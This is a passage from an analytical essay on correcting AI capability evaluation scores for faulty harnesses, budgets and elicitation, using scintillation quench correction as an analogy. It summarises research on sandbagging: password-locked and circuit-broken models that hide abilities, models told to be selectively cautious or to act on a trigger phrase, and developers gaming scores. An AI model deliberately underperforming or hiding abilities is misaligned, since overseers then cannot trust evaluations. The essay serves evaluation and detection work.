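Other models had different problems. A policy warning from the developer appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in every message. The harness prompted the model to continue after each message without a call, which used up tokens and cluttered the history. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to high. The log of malformed tool requests was almost empty, so an evaluator who checked only that log would have concluded that the tools were working well.

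Several older models also gave up on hard tasks. They called fewer tools and wrote long messages saying that the task was impossible or asking the user for help. Giving up is weak evidence that the harness is holding a model back, because the task may be beyond the model. Refusals and crashes depend less on ability, so they are better evidence that something else is lowering the score. AISI could not tell whether fixing these problems would have raised the pass rates, though it thought B4's might have been much higher.

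Evaluators can use another language model to search the transcripts. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 of them for one type of statement. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people also read some transcripts. It suggests choosing attempts that hit a token limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by models that solved harder ones. Both methods depend on good records. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing long agent runs, notes that reviewers can inspect only the events and token counts that the original logs contain.

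### METR's rules for sorting failures

METR's guidelines give a procedure for deciding whether to count a failure against the model once evaluators have found the problem that caused it. Evaluators improve the harness on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final score. They start with basic elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. They then sort the remaining failures into three categories.

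| Category | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Refusal, cut-off instructions, wrong time limit | Fix or work around every one | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real failure | Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, forgetting the goal | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
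| Tradeoff | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Look for a fix that also suits other tasks | Leave it as a failure, or choose to treat it as spurious |

A tradeoff is easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a model told to check its work less often will finish more long tasks but may make more mistakes on short ones.

Evaluators keep working on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They may stop sooner if they have addressed the five most important types and new ones keep appearing.

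Bugs always count as spurious failures, but a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR calls a habit spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognise it accurately, and if it recurs in mostly the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks should be easier than they are may have a spurious habit. METR counts it as a real failure if a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its token use.

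If a model passes 30 of 100 tasks and 20 of its failures are spurious, counting those 20 as successes raises its score to 50. That is probably too high, because the model might have failed some of them anyway. For a safety decision, though, overestimating the score is a safer error than leaving it at 30. Rerunning the tasks gives a better estimate, but it takes more effort and requires a working fix for whatever caused the failures.

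Sorting the failures takes judgement, and a developer who wants a low score has a reason to call them real. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts of failed test runs and check the explanation for each. If excluding or rerunning attempts makes the score significantly lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have fitted the harness too closely to the development tasks. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one.

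METR had not run a full evaluation under these rules when it published them, and the categories were untested. The procedure is a sensible way to organise the work, but no one had measured how often the sorting was wrong.

### Probe tasks as an external standard

Most of the signs described so far can also come from a weak model. Probe tasks would avoid this problem because the evaluator knows in advance that the model can do them. The design below is a proposal.

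Checking that the model passes 20 easy tasks in the harness would catch a broken harness but miss many lesser faults. Suppose a fault makes a third of all tool requests fail, so the model has to repeat them, and the harness stops every attempt after 100 steps. An easy task that should take 10 steps takes about 15, and the model still passes. A real task that should take 80 steps takes about 120, so the harness usually stops the model before it finishes, and the model fails most of the long tasks it would otherwise have passed.

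Easy probes scored as pass or fail therefore behave like phosphorus-32, whose count hardly changes when quench removes most of the light. A probe should give a graded reading, as the external standard does. The reading could be the number of steps, the tokens used or the share of tool requests that fail. In this example, the step count rises by half. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, token use more than doubles, from about 55,000 to 120,000. Twenty such probes would make about 300 tool requests, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about three percentage points.

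Evaluators should first confirm that the model can do the probes by seeing it pass them repeatedly in other harnesses. Those runs also provide a baseline for token counts. Some models write more than others, so a high count is hard to interpret until the evaluator divides it by the same model's count in a good harness. In scintillation counting, setting the tSIE of an unquenched vial to 1,000 likewise provides a baseline. Evaluators may be able to check a harness thoroughly for a few short probes even when they can't do so for the real tasks.

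The probes must also use the same parts of the harness as the real tasks, including the prompt template, tools, limits and scoring code. Just as an external standard can miss tritium stuck to a filter, a harmless file-editing probe might have missed B4's refusals, because the model may refuse only when asked to hack something. A beginner's hacking exercise would be a better probe for that evaluation.

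Some probes need to be long as well as easy, because a harness compresses the history only after it has grown. For example, the model could look up one number in each of 200 files and report the total. If the harness's summaries drop earlier numbers, the model will give a wrong answer or have to reopen files. However, a model is less certain to pass a long probe. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish 200 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time, so the baseline matters here too.

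Even good probes show only whether a harness interferes with work the model can already do, not whether a better tool or scaffold would let it solve harder tasks. A harness with only a command line could get a perfect reading on every probe, and the model could still score several points lower in it than in a harness with good file-editing tools.

METR suggests similar checks on the whole evaluation procedure. One is to run a reference model, and another is to test the procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to act less capable unless it is given a password. If the elicitation works, the lock should not affect the final score. This tests whether evaluators can elicit abilities that a model has been trained not to show, while a probe tests one model in one harness.

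Evaluators can also look for losses when they change harnesses. When METR (2026) moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which makes a very large loss unlikely. But METR changed the set of tasks at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness.

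### Tests against a known loss

A laboratory can test a quench indicator by adding quencher to a vial and checking that the reading changes. Evaluators can similarly introduce or remove a known fault and check whether the indicator tracks the change in score. Most of these indicators are supported only by weaker evidence.

Dubois and colleagues built a scanner that is very good at detecting refusals. They made it after models did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and a search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals. The final version used a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from full cooperation to persistent refusal. In a test on 400 samples, it chose the same category as a human reviewer 99% of the time. The test doesn't show how many more tasks the models would have solved if they hadn't refused. Dubois and colleagues say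 it is still an open question which patterns in transcripts predict the outcomes that evaluators care about.

Person-fit statistics have passed a more direct test, though on a different kind of distortion. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used 196 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request, only on the type of harm they handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They flagged any run whose answers were as odd as those of the oddest 10% of 171 ordinary models. This caught at least 80% of the cases where the caution was selective.

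The person-fit statistic is poorly suited to a model that changes its behaviour on every request, because such a model may look like an ordinary, more cautious one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues handled that case by giving the model a 40-question test and comparing the result with an earlier estimate of its ability. This resembles an external standard because it relies on a value known beforehand. But the instructions in the experiment made models look safer, which raised their scores. The experiment also involved no broken tools or short budgets. Person-fit might well detect a harness that crashes at random, but this experiment doesn't test that.

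Budget cut-offs are the best-supported sign that a harness is making a model fail tasks it could solve, because researchers have raised the limits and rerun the tasks. When AISI raised its budgets, models solved hacking tasks that they had failed with smaller ones. But a model that is cut off would not always have succeeded with a higher limit. In Liu and Han's runs, Qwen3.8-27B's history overflowed on some tasks, and the model failed most of those tasks even in harnesses that avoided the overflow. Raising OpenCode's cap on replies also brought no clear gain.

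METR suggested the reversed S and the variation between runs as warning signs but did not test them, and probe tasks in the form proposed here have not been tested either. Testing the probes would take fairly little work. Evaluators could make a good harness drop one tool request in twenty, then one in ten, then one in five, and compare the probe results with the scores on real tasks at each rate.

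## How a correction could be estimated

Once evaluators know that a harness is losing successes, they need to estimate how many. If the cause is a known bug, METR's rule of fixing it and rerunning the task is enough. A correction is for losses that evaluators can detect but can't remove, for example because a larger budget costs too much or nobody can run the model in a better harness any more.

Evaluators could estimate such a loss in three ways, each modeled on a method from scintillation counting. They could make a quench curve by running reference models in deliberately worsened harnesses. They could plant an ability in the model as an internal standard. Or they could measure the score at several token budgets and extend the curve, as in integral counting. All three are proposals, although researchers have tested parts of each.

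### A quench curve for a harness

To make the curve, evaluators start with a good harness and at least two reference models whose best-elicited scores they know. They make the harness worse in steps, for example by dropping a growing share of the tool requests. At each step, every reference model attempts both the probe tasks and the real tasks. The probe reading, scaled so that a perfect harness would give 100, is the quench indicator. The new model then attempts the same probes and tasks in the harness under test, and the evaluators correct its score for the loss the reference models had at the same probe reading.

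In this invented example, the reference models get their best-elicited scores at a reading of 98, so their efficiency there is 1.

| Probe reading | Model A's score | Model A's efficiency | Model B's score | Model B's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 80% | 1.00 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 95 | 72% | 0.90 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 90 | 60% | 0.75 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 80 | 40% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.25 |

A new model scores 45% at a reading of 90. Dividing by model A's efficiency of 0.75 gives a corrected score of 60%, but dividing by model B's efficiency of 0.50 gives 90%. If the new model had scored 45% at a reading of 80, dividing by model B's efficiency at that reading would have given 180%, which is impossible.

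The two reference models do agree if the loss is expressed in odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Model A's odds are 80/20 = 4 in the good harness and 60/40 = 1.5 at a reading of 90. Model B's odds fall from 40/60 = 0.67 to 20/80 = 0.25. Both fall by a factor of 8/3, so the correction for the new model is

**corrected odds = 45/55 × 8/3 = 2.18**

which is a score of 2.18/3.18, or about 69%. The models also agree at the other readings, where the factor is about 1.6 at 95 and 6 at 80. One curve of this factor against the probe reading would therefore serve both models, whereas efficiency needs a separate curve for each. Real models are unlikely to agree so neatly.

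Testing two reference models on four versions of the harness requires eight full runs. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so the curve would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000. A curve based on 100 hacking tasks would cost up to $8,000, at the rate of about $10 per attempt that AISI paid at its full budget. One curve is affordable, but each new type of fault or task may need another.

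### Why the scale of the correction matters

The right scale for the correction depends on how the harness lowers the score. Suppose the harness crashes at random in a quarter of attempts. Every model's success rate then falls to three quarters of its true value, so model A drops from 80% to 60% and model B from 40% to 30%. In this case, dividing by 0.75 is correct, and a measured 45% becomes 60%. The odds factor from model A would give 69%, nine points too high.

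Other faults make every task somewhat harder. In the item response formula, if the discrimination is 1, the odds that a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b are

**odds = e^(θ − b)**

If working without a good editing tool lowers a model's ability by a fixed amount c, its odds of success on every task fall by the same factor, e^c. A strong model keeps most of its successes because most of the tasks are well within its ability, while a weak model loses a large share. Similarly, when phosphorus-32 and tritium lose the same fraction of light, phosphorus-32 keeps most of its counts and tritium loses a large share.

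An evaluator with only model A couldn't tell these two kinds of fault apart, because both lower model A's score from 80% to 60%. The evaluator could tell them apart with model B, whose score falls to 30% if the harness crashes and to 20% if the tasks become harder. The reference models should therefore differ in ability, preferably with one above the new model and one below it.

Odds also have a drawback when the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half of a test and a 10% chance in the other half, for a score of 50%. A fault that divides the odds on every task by 8/3 lowers these chances to 77% and 4%, so the overall score falls to 41%. The odds of the overall score fall by a factor of only about 1.5. So a factor calculated from overall scores depends on the mix of tasks and on how strong the model is. Evaluators can limit this problem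 by giving the reference models the same tasks as the new model. With enough data, they can estimate each task's difficulty and correct task by task.

### Sampling error in the corrected score

Suppose the new model's 45% comes from passing 45 of 100 tasks. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability. The interval depends on the results and on a starting assumption about the success rate. Assuming every rate is equally likely before testing, the 95% interval is 36% to 55%. Multiplying the odds at both ends by 8/3 gives a corrected interval of about 60% to 76%.

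That calculation treats the factor as exact, but each reference score has its own sampling error. The errors are easiest to combine in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a score p on n tasks,

**standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))**

The standard error for the new model is 0.20. If each reference score also comes from 100 tasks, the standard error of the logarithm of the factor, averaged over the two models, is 0.23. The combined standard error is √(0.20² + 0.23²) = 0.30, which widens the interval to 55–80%. The true interval may be somewhat narrower because all the models attempt the same tasks.

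Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't give the same precision as attempting many different tasks. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) gave several models ten attempts at each task in GAIA, the test for AI assistants. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. If this were true of all tasks, ten attempts at each of ten tasks would give no more information than one attempt at each, and the standard error of a 45% score would be 16 points instead of the 5 expected from 100 independent attempts. For such data, Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate instead of treating all attempts as equally likely to succeed.

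### Estimating the correction from existing results

Public leaderboards contain results for many models in many scaffolds, so it may be possible to estimate a correction without making any harness worse. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts:

**log-odds of passing = model's ability + scaffold's ability − task's difficulty**

The difference between two scaffolds' abilities is the logarithm of an odds factor like the 8/3 in the example. If other models have run in both scaffolds, evaluators can estimate that difference and add it to the log-odds of a model that has run in only one.

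Ge and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model and scaffold that they left out of the fit. Given one successful and one failed run on SWE-bench Verified, the formula assigned the higher chance of success to the successful run 93% of the time. A simpler rule that used only each task's average success rate did so 85% of the time.

These results are weak evidence for adding the two abilities, because the measure depends on ranking and gives little information about the size of a correction. Ge and colleagues also tested seven other ways of combining the abilities on held-out results from the same benchmark. Taking only the larger ability, or only the smaller, did almost as well as adding them (0.937 against 0.939). Letting models differ in how strongly they responded to scaffolds did no better than simple addition.

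In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) adds a term for each pairing of model and scaffold, because a scaffold can suit some models better than others. He analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and predicted the scores of runs he had left out. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the two had never appeared together.

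| How the score was predicted | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold effects added in log-odds | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Model and scaffold averages added in percentage points | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Average of the same model's other runs, ignoring the scaffold | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Log-odds look far better than percentage points, but part of the gap comes from how the effects were estimated rather than from the choice of scale. The percentage-point rule uses each scaffold's raw average, which is high if only strong models have used that scaffold, so the rule counts those models' strength twice. The log-odds method avoids this by estimating all the effects together. A percentage-point rule that did the same might have come much closer to the log-odds results.

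Compared with the last row, taking the scaffold into account lowered the error by only 0.8 points on one benchmark and raised it by 0.2 on the other. This suggests that correcting for the difference between two decent scaffolds is often not worth the effort. It doesn't rule out a useful correction for a badly faulty harness, because leaderboards mostly contain scaffolds that their developers considered good enough to submit.

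Leaderboards also make it hard to tell whether a good result comes from the scaffold or the model. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Bulut attributes 38% of the variance in ability to scaffolds across all the runs, but the share was 14%, with an interval of 2% to 39%, in the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the overlap was much better, the share was 8%. *MedicalHarness* avoids the problem by running every model in every harness, with repeats. Evaluators who build their own calibration set can do the same. They could also be more confident about cause and effect than someone analysing runs that developers chose to submit, because they would choose the faults themselves.

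Gross errors have to be removed from the data first. Bulut found two SWE-bench files whose task results contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6% but listed every task as unresolved, and the other had a reported score of 52.8% but listed about 90% of tasks as unresolved. Including them would have made the variance of the pairing term more than five times as large.

### When models lose different amounts

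The pairing term matters for the invented example because the new model may not lose the same factor as the reference models. The term's standard deviation in log-odds was 0.31 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified. A correction from one harness to another involves two such terms, one per harness, for the new model and for each reference model. Even with the smaller standard deviation, the interval for the corrected score widens from 55–80% to 39–88%, which includes the uncorrected score of 45%.

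That interval is probably too wide, because the pairing term also includes random variation between runs and differences between versions of the same scaffold. Two versions of one harness are also more alike than two separate products. But if the variation is anywhere near this large, more testing won't make the estimate precise. Even with unlimited tasks and reference models, the interval would still be 48% to 84%, because the new model's own response to the harness would remain unknown. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors from the choice of questions, prompt wordings and reruns, which shrink with more data, from the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, which doesn't.

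A short test in a good harness is better than a correction when one is possible. When Bulut chose 25 SWE-bench tasks one at a time, each matched to the current estimate of the agent's ability, the estimated score was within 3.2 points of the full result on average. Ge and colleagues found that a prediction from the model and scaffold alone was about as accurate as running ten tasks chosen at random. A calibration curve is most useful when even a short test is impossible, such as when a published score is old and the developer has since withdrawn the model.

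The same statistical methods can estimate the effect of a single setting. Luettgau and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to 11,650 attempts at GAIA by four language models. A hierarchical model estimates the effects of tasks, difficulty levels and language models together. It also pulls estimates based on few attempts toward their group's average, which makes it suitable for evaluations that are too expensive to repeat often. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Using o3-mini to correct o1's low-effort score on hard tasks would therefore raise a score that needed no correction.

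Luettgau and colleagues estimated how much the setting mattered but did not calculate corrected scores. Their analysis also shows why statistics alone can't provide a correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without reasoning, so their estimated effects of reasoning came from the starting assumptions. Those estimates were close to zero, but they don't show that more reasoning would have made no difference.

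### Planted abilities as an internal standard

The nearest equivalent of adding tritium to a vial is to train a known ability into a copy of the model, hide that ability, and measure how much of it elicitation recovers. Using a copy keeps this internal standard from altering the original model.

Evaluators would measure the copy's score three times: with the ability hidden, after elicitation, and with the ability fully available. Then

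**recovery = (score after elicitation − hidden score) / (full score − hidden score)**

Suppose the copy scores 10% with the ability hidden, 50% after elicitation and 60% with the ability available. Elicitation has then recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, or 80%. If the same elicitation raises the original model's score on hacking tasks from 20% to 40%, the evaluators might assume that this 20-point gain is also 80% of the full gain. The full gain would then be 25 points, and the corrected score would be 45%.

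Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the first part of this procedure in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, but they did not use the results to correct a score. They password-locked DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters by training them to imitate a much weaker model when the password was absent. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU test.

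Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. On mathematics, code and MMLU, the final score came close to the score with the password. On explaining faults in code, it stayed well below when the examples were reference explanations, but came very close when Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

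Training on weaker examples recovered less of the locked models' capability. Answers from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's level but often left them far below the level they reached with the password, no matter how many examples they received. For a very capable model, human experts may not be able to write examples as good as the model's best work.

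Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability for writing code and explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model so poor at mathematics that training had few correct answers to reward. How much ability this method recovers thus depends partly on how well the model performs before training.

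In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made planted abilities harder to find by using a method called circuit-breaking in addition to password-locking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a later study that used the same two kinds of model, describes circuit-breaking as training a password-locked model further so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is absent.

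Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the actual ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. When the circuit-broken model had to write code, only fine-tuning worked. Combining methods generally helped. Prompting therefore has no single recovery rate. An evaluator who had measured it only with multiple-choice questions would have concluded that prompting was enough and missed the model's ability to write code.

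### Whether a planted ability behaves like a natural one

An internal standard works only if the added tritium mixes with the cocktail in the same way as the tritium already in the sample. Similarly, planted abilities may not be hidden in the same way as natural ones, because a password lock is a simple rule added late in training. Natural abilities may be hidden for more complicated reasons, or may never have been prominent enough in training for a few examples to bring them out.

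Some of Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that their locks were shallow. On two of the four main tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised its accuracy. In a separate experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability to the same extent as those locked later by fine-tuning. The number of examples was still small, which is somewhat reassuring, but the task was only to apply a series of simple invented functions to four digits.

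*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may also be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. If planted abilities are generally easier to recover, the correction will be too small. In the example with 80% recovery, if the elicitation had found only half of the natural ability, the true score would be 60%, not 45%.

A poor result is more informative than a good one. If an elicitation method recovers only 30% of an easily recovered planted ability, it will probably miss much of a natural one too. If it recovers 95%, it has passed a necessary check, but evaluators still don't know how much of a natural ability it recovers. They could test whether the two recovery rates are related by using older models whose scores have risen since release as people found better ways to use them. For each model, they would compare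 the share of a planted ability that the original elicitation method recovers with the share of the later score that it had found.

The lock also limits what these experiments can measure, because it is in the model's weights and a larger token budget or a repaired tool won't necessarily open it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their method gives little indication of what a model could do with better tools. To measure losses from a harness, evaluators could instead add an ability without a lock, for example by training a copy of the model to work with an invented file format. They would then measure this ability in both a good harness and the one under test. This would be closer to adding tritium to a vial, but it is untested.

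Either version requires permission to fine-tune the model, which outside evaluators often don't have. The evaluators also need to check that the training didn't change the model's other scores.

### Extending the score to larger budgets

An evaluator could treat token budgets like the cutoffs in integral counting, recording the score at several budgets and extrapolating the curve to a larger one. This requires no reference model or fine-tuning. One long run can provide all the scores, because the evaluator can count the tasks the model had solved by each point. A single run is enough only if the model isn't told its budget, since a model told it had a smaller budget might work differently.

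Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 30 within 1 million tokens each, another 10 by 2 million and another 5 by 4 million. The second doubling of the budget added half as many successes as the first. If every later doubling also adds half as many as the one before, the score levels off at

**plateau = latest score + (last gain)² / (previous gain − last gain)**

which is 45 + 25/5 = 50%.

But the last gain is only five tasks, and by chance it could easily have been three or seven. The estimated plateau would be 44% with three and 63% with seven. If the last gain had been ten, the formula would give no plateau. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, chance would move the estimate only between about 48% and 53%. Even then, the estimate depends on the assumption that the gains keep halving.

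The way attempts end can give a firmer upper limit on the score. Suppose that at 4 million tokens the model has solved 45 of 100 tasks, submitted wrong answers and stopped on 48, and been cut off on 7. A larger budget can change only those last 7 attempts, so the score cannot exceed 52%. This limit doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, but it assumes that the harness allows no second submission and that the model wouldn't have kept working if told it had a larger budget. In a scaffold that accepts hundreds of answers, as AISI's did, few attempts may end on their own, which would make the limit too high to be useful.

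A flat curve is better evidence of a plateau if it stays flat over at least a tenfold increase in budget, the test has enough tasks to reveal a small rise, and few attempts reach the limit. HealthBench is a reasonable candidate, but Terminal-Bench and AISI's hacking tasks are not, because their scores were still rising at the largest budgets.

A curve can also level off and then rise again. If a test had 60 short tasks that a model solves within 1 million tokens and 40 long ones that it needs at least 30 million to solve, the score would stay at 60% from 1 million to 30 million tokens and then start to climb. This could happen in practice, since AISI's simulated network attack needed at least 30 million tokens. Evaluators should plot short and long tasks separately, and shouldn't infer a plateau for long tasks from a curve made mostly of short ones.

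Integral counting has a natural endpoint, the detection threshold, but a token budget has no maximum. If a model scores 45% with 10 million tokens and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase, extrapolating that trend gives 100% at about 3 trillion tokens per task. At AISI's rate of about $10 for 50 million tokens, each attempt would cost more than $600,000.

It makes more sense to choose a budget that a serious user could afford and extend the curve only that far. For the same model, the estimate at 100 million tokens would be 55%. Evaluators can check such an estimate by, for example, fitting the curve only to data up to 5 million tokens and comparing its prediction at 50 million with the real score. They should measure the slope on the new model where they can. Newer models have usually gained more from large budgets, so a slope from an older reference model would probably make the correction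 too small.

Extending the budget corrects only for underestimation caused by too small a budget. A model with a broken tool may level off at 30% because the remaining tasks need that tool, and its curve would look the same as that of a model at the limit of its ability. Evaluators therefore need to run the probe tasks before they trust a plateau.

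## Where the analogy fails

A quench correction depends on assumptions so safe for a vial of tritium that laboratories rarely state them. The vial has a definite activity, and nothing that brightens the flashes adds radioactivity. One reading is enough to find the efficiency, some light always gets through, and the sample does not react to being counted. Any large error makes the count too low. Most of these assumptions hold for an AI evaluation only in a weaker form. The riskiest is that the sample does not react to being measured, because this assumption can fail without leaving any sign.

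### What "true capability" means

A model's capability, unlike a vial's activity, depends on the task and the available resources. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability relative to a set of questions and a set of prompts. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that a comparison must also fix how much work the system may do, how much outside information it gets, and what counts as part of the system. One chess engine may play better with little computation, while another gains more from a large computation budget.

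The same can happen with language models. Suppose one model scores 45% with 1 million tokens per task and 50% with 50 million, while another scores 35% and 70% at the same budgets. Which model is more capable then depends on the budget chosen.

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person or animal knows, from performance, what it actually does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two cases in which they seemed to differ. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but perhaps only because they can't control their hands well. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows, which require no hand control, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Similarly, chimpanzees may fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people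 and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that the ability really was missing. In both cases, the researchers removed the obstacle rather than calculating how much it had reduced performance.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to AI. They think most practitioners assume that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, which include the prompt, the scaffold and everything else outside the model's weights. Harding and Sharadin add that the model must be "trying", by which they mean only that its output is best explained as being directed at the task. One test is whether the output changes when the problem changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets 23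 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

This account fits the idea that a bad harness hides an ability without removing it, but it doesn't provide a true score. It gives a yes or no for each ability, and the answer depends on how broadly one defines it. Suppose a model solves tasks 1 to 60 of a 100-task software repair test in one harness and tasks 41 to 90 in another. If the ability is software repair in general, the model has to use the same harness for every task, and its best score is 60%. If each repair counts as a separate ability, the model has 90 of them. I don't see any fact about the model that would make either number the true score.

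An evaluator can avoid the problem by correcting only to a best-elicited score, with a stated harness, budget and date. In the example above, that score is 60% if the stated procedure allows one harness and 90% if it allows a choice of harness for each task. Many useful measurements are defined by a procedure in this way. The octane rating of petrol, for example, is the result of a test in a specified engine.

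The standards are still less stable than a laboratory's. A tritium standard loses about 5.5% of its activity each year, but a technician can calculate what remains. A reference model's best-elicited score rises whenever someone finds a better harness. In the invented example with two reference models, if someone later raised the stronger one's best score from 80% to 90%, the odds factor from that model would rise from 8/3 to 6. The new model's corrected score would then rise from 69% to 83%, even though nobody had retested it.

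The assumption holds for a stated best-elicited score but not for "true capability". A corrected score of 69% is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies what it was corrected to.

### Help that adds ability

Bleaching a blood sample makes the flashes brighter without adding any tritium, but helping a model can supply part of the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a dispute over puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the model must change a new string in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet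 requires the solver to count positions, which the models couldn't do well without a tool for running Python. If so, the lack of that tool was a kind of quench. But someone who considers counting positions part of the puzzle would say that Python supplies some of the ability the models lack. More accurate scores wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is about which abilities the puzzles should test.

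Sunehag defines what counts as the system and keeps to that definition. If the system is the model plus the program that runs it, a prompt written by the program is the system's own work, while a hint from a person is outside help. If the system is the model alone, both are outside help. Either definition is reasonable, as long as evaluators apply the same one to the reference models and the new model.

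A control run with a very weak model can show how much of a score comes from the tools. Suppose a harness for hacking tasks includes a program that carries out common attacks automatically, and a strong model scores 60% in it. If the weak model scores 50% in the same harness, most of the strong model's successes probably require little capability from the model.

Hints need a similar check. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), one step in producing the hints used the correct answers, so the researchers tested whether the hints leaked them. They gave a separate solver each hint and the four answer options, but not the image or the question. The solver did not do significantly better than it did with the options alone, or than the 25% expected from guessing. A hint that passes this test may still supply part of the solution. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) addresses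 this problem by measuring performance on a task unaided, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false ones. If a model scores 40% unaided and 70% with correct earlier results, the evaluator can report both numbers instead of treating 70% as the model's unaided capability.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one, though fairly good evidence if the training was very light. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead consider what the original model could produce in practice in a limited number of attempts. They call training elicitation if it makes those answers more frequent, and creation if it adds answers the model could not previously produce within that limit.

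Their mathematics shows why the starting point matters so much. Many training methods reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one then change as follows:

**odds after training = odds before × e^(reward gap / β)**

If the reward gap (how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one) is 1 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts will then be right about 96% of the time, while one that was right once in a trillion attempts will be right about once in 45 million. Before training, both would probably have scored zero on a test of 100 tasks.

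In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information the training had to supply. For each training example, they record how many bits the model needs to encode the correct answer before it learns from that example. They subtract the number of bits the finished model needs for a new example, then add up the differences.

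Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer, the loss from guessing blindly among four options, and both end at 0.2. The first gets there after three examples, absorbing about 5 bits, while the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, absorbing about 900. The first model probably had the ability already, and the second probably learned it. This isn't proof, because one example can rule out many possible rules, so a little training might teach something simple but new. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the answer format.

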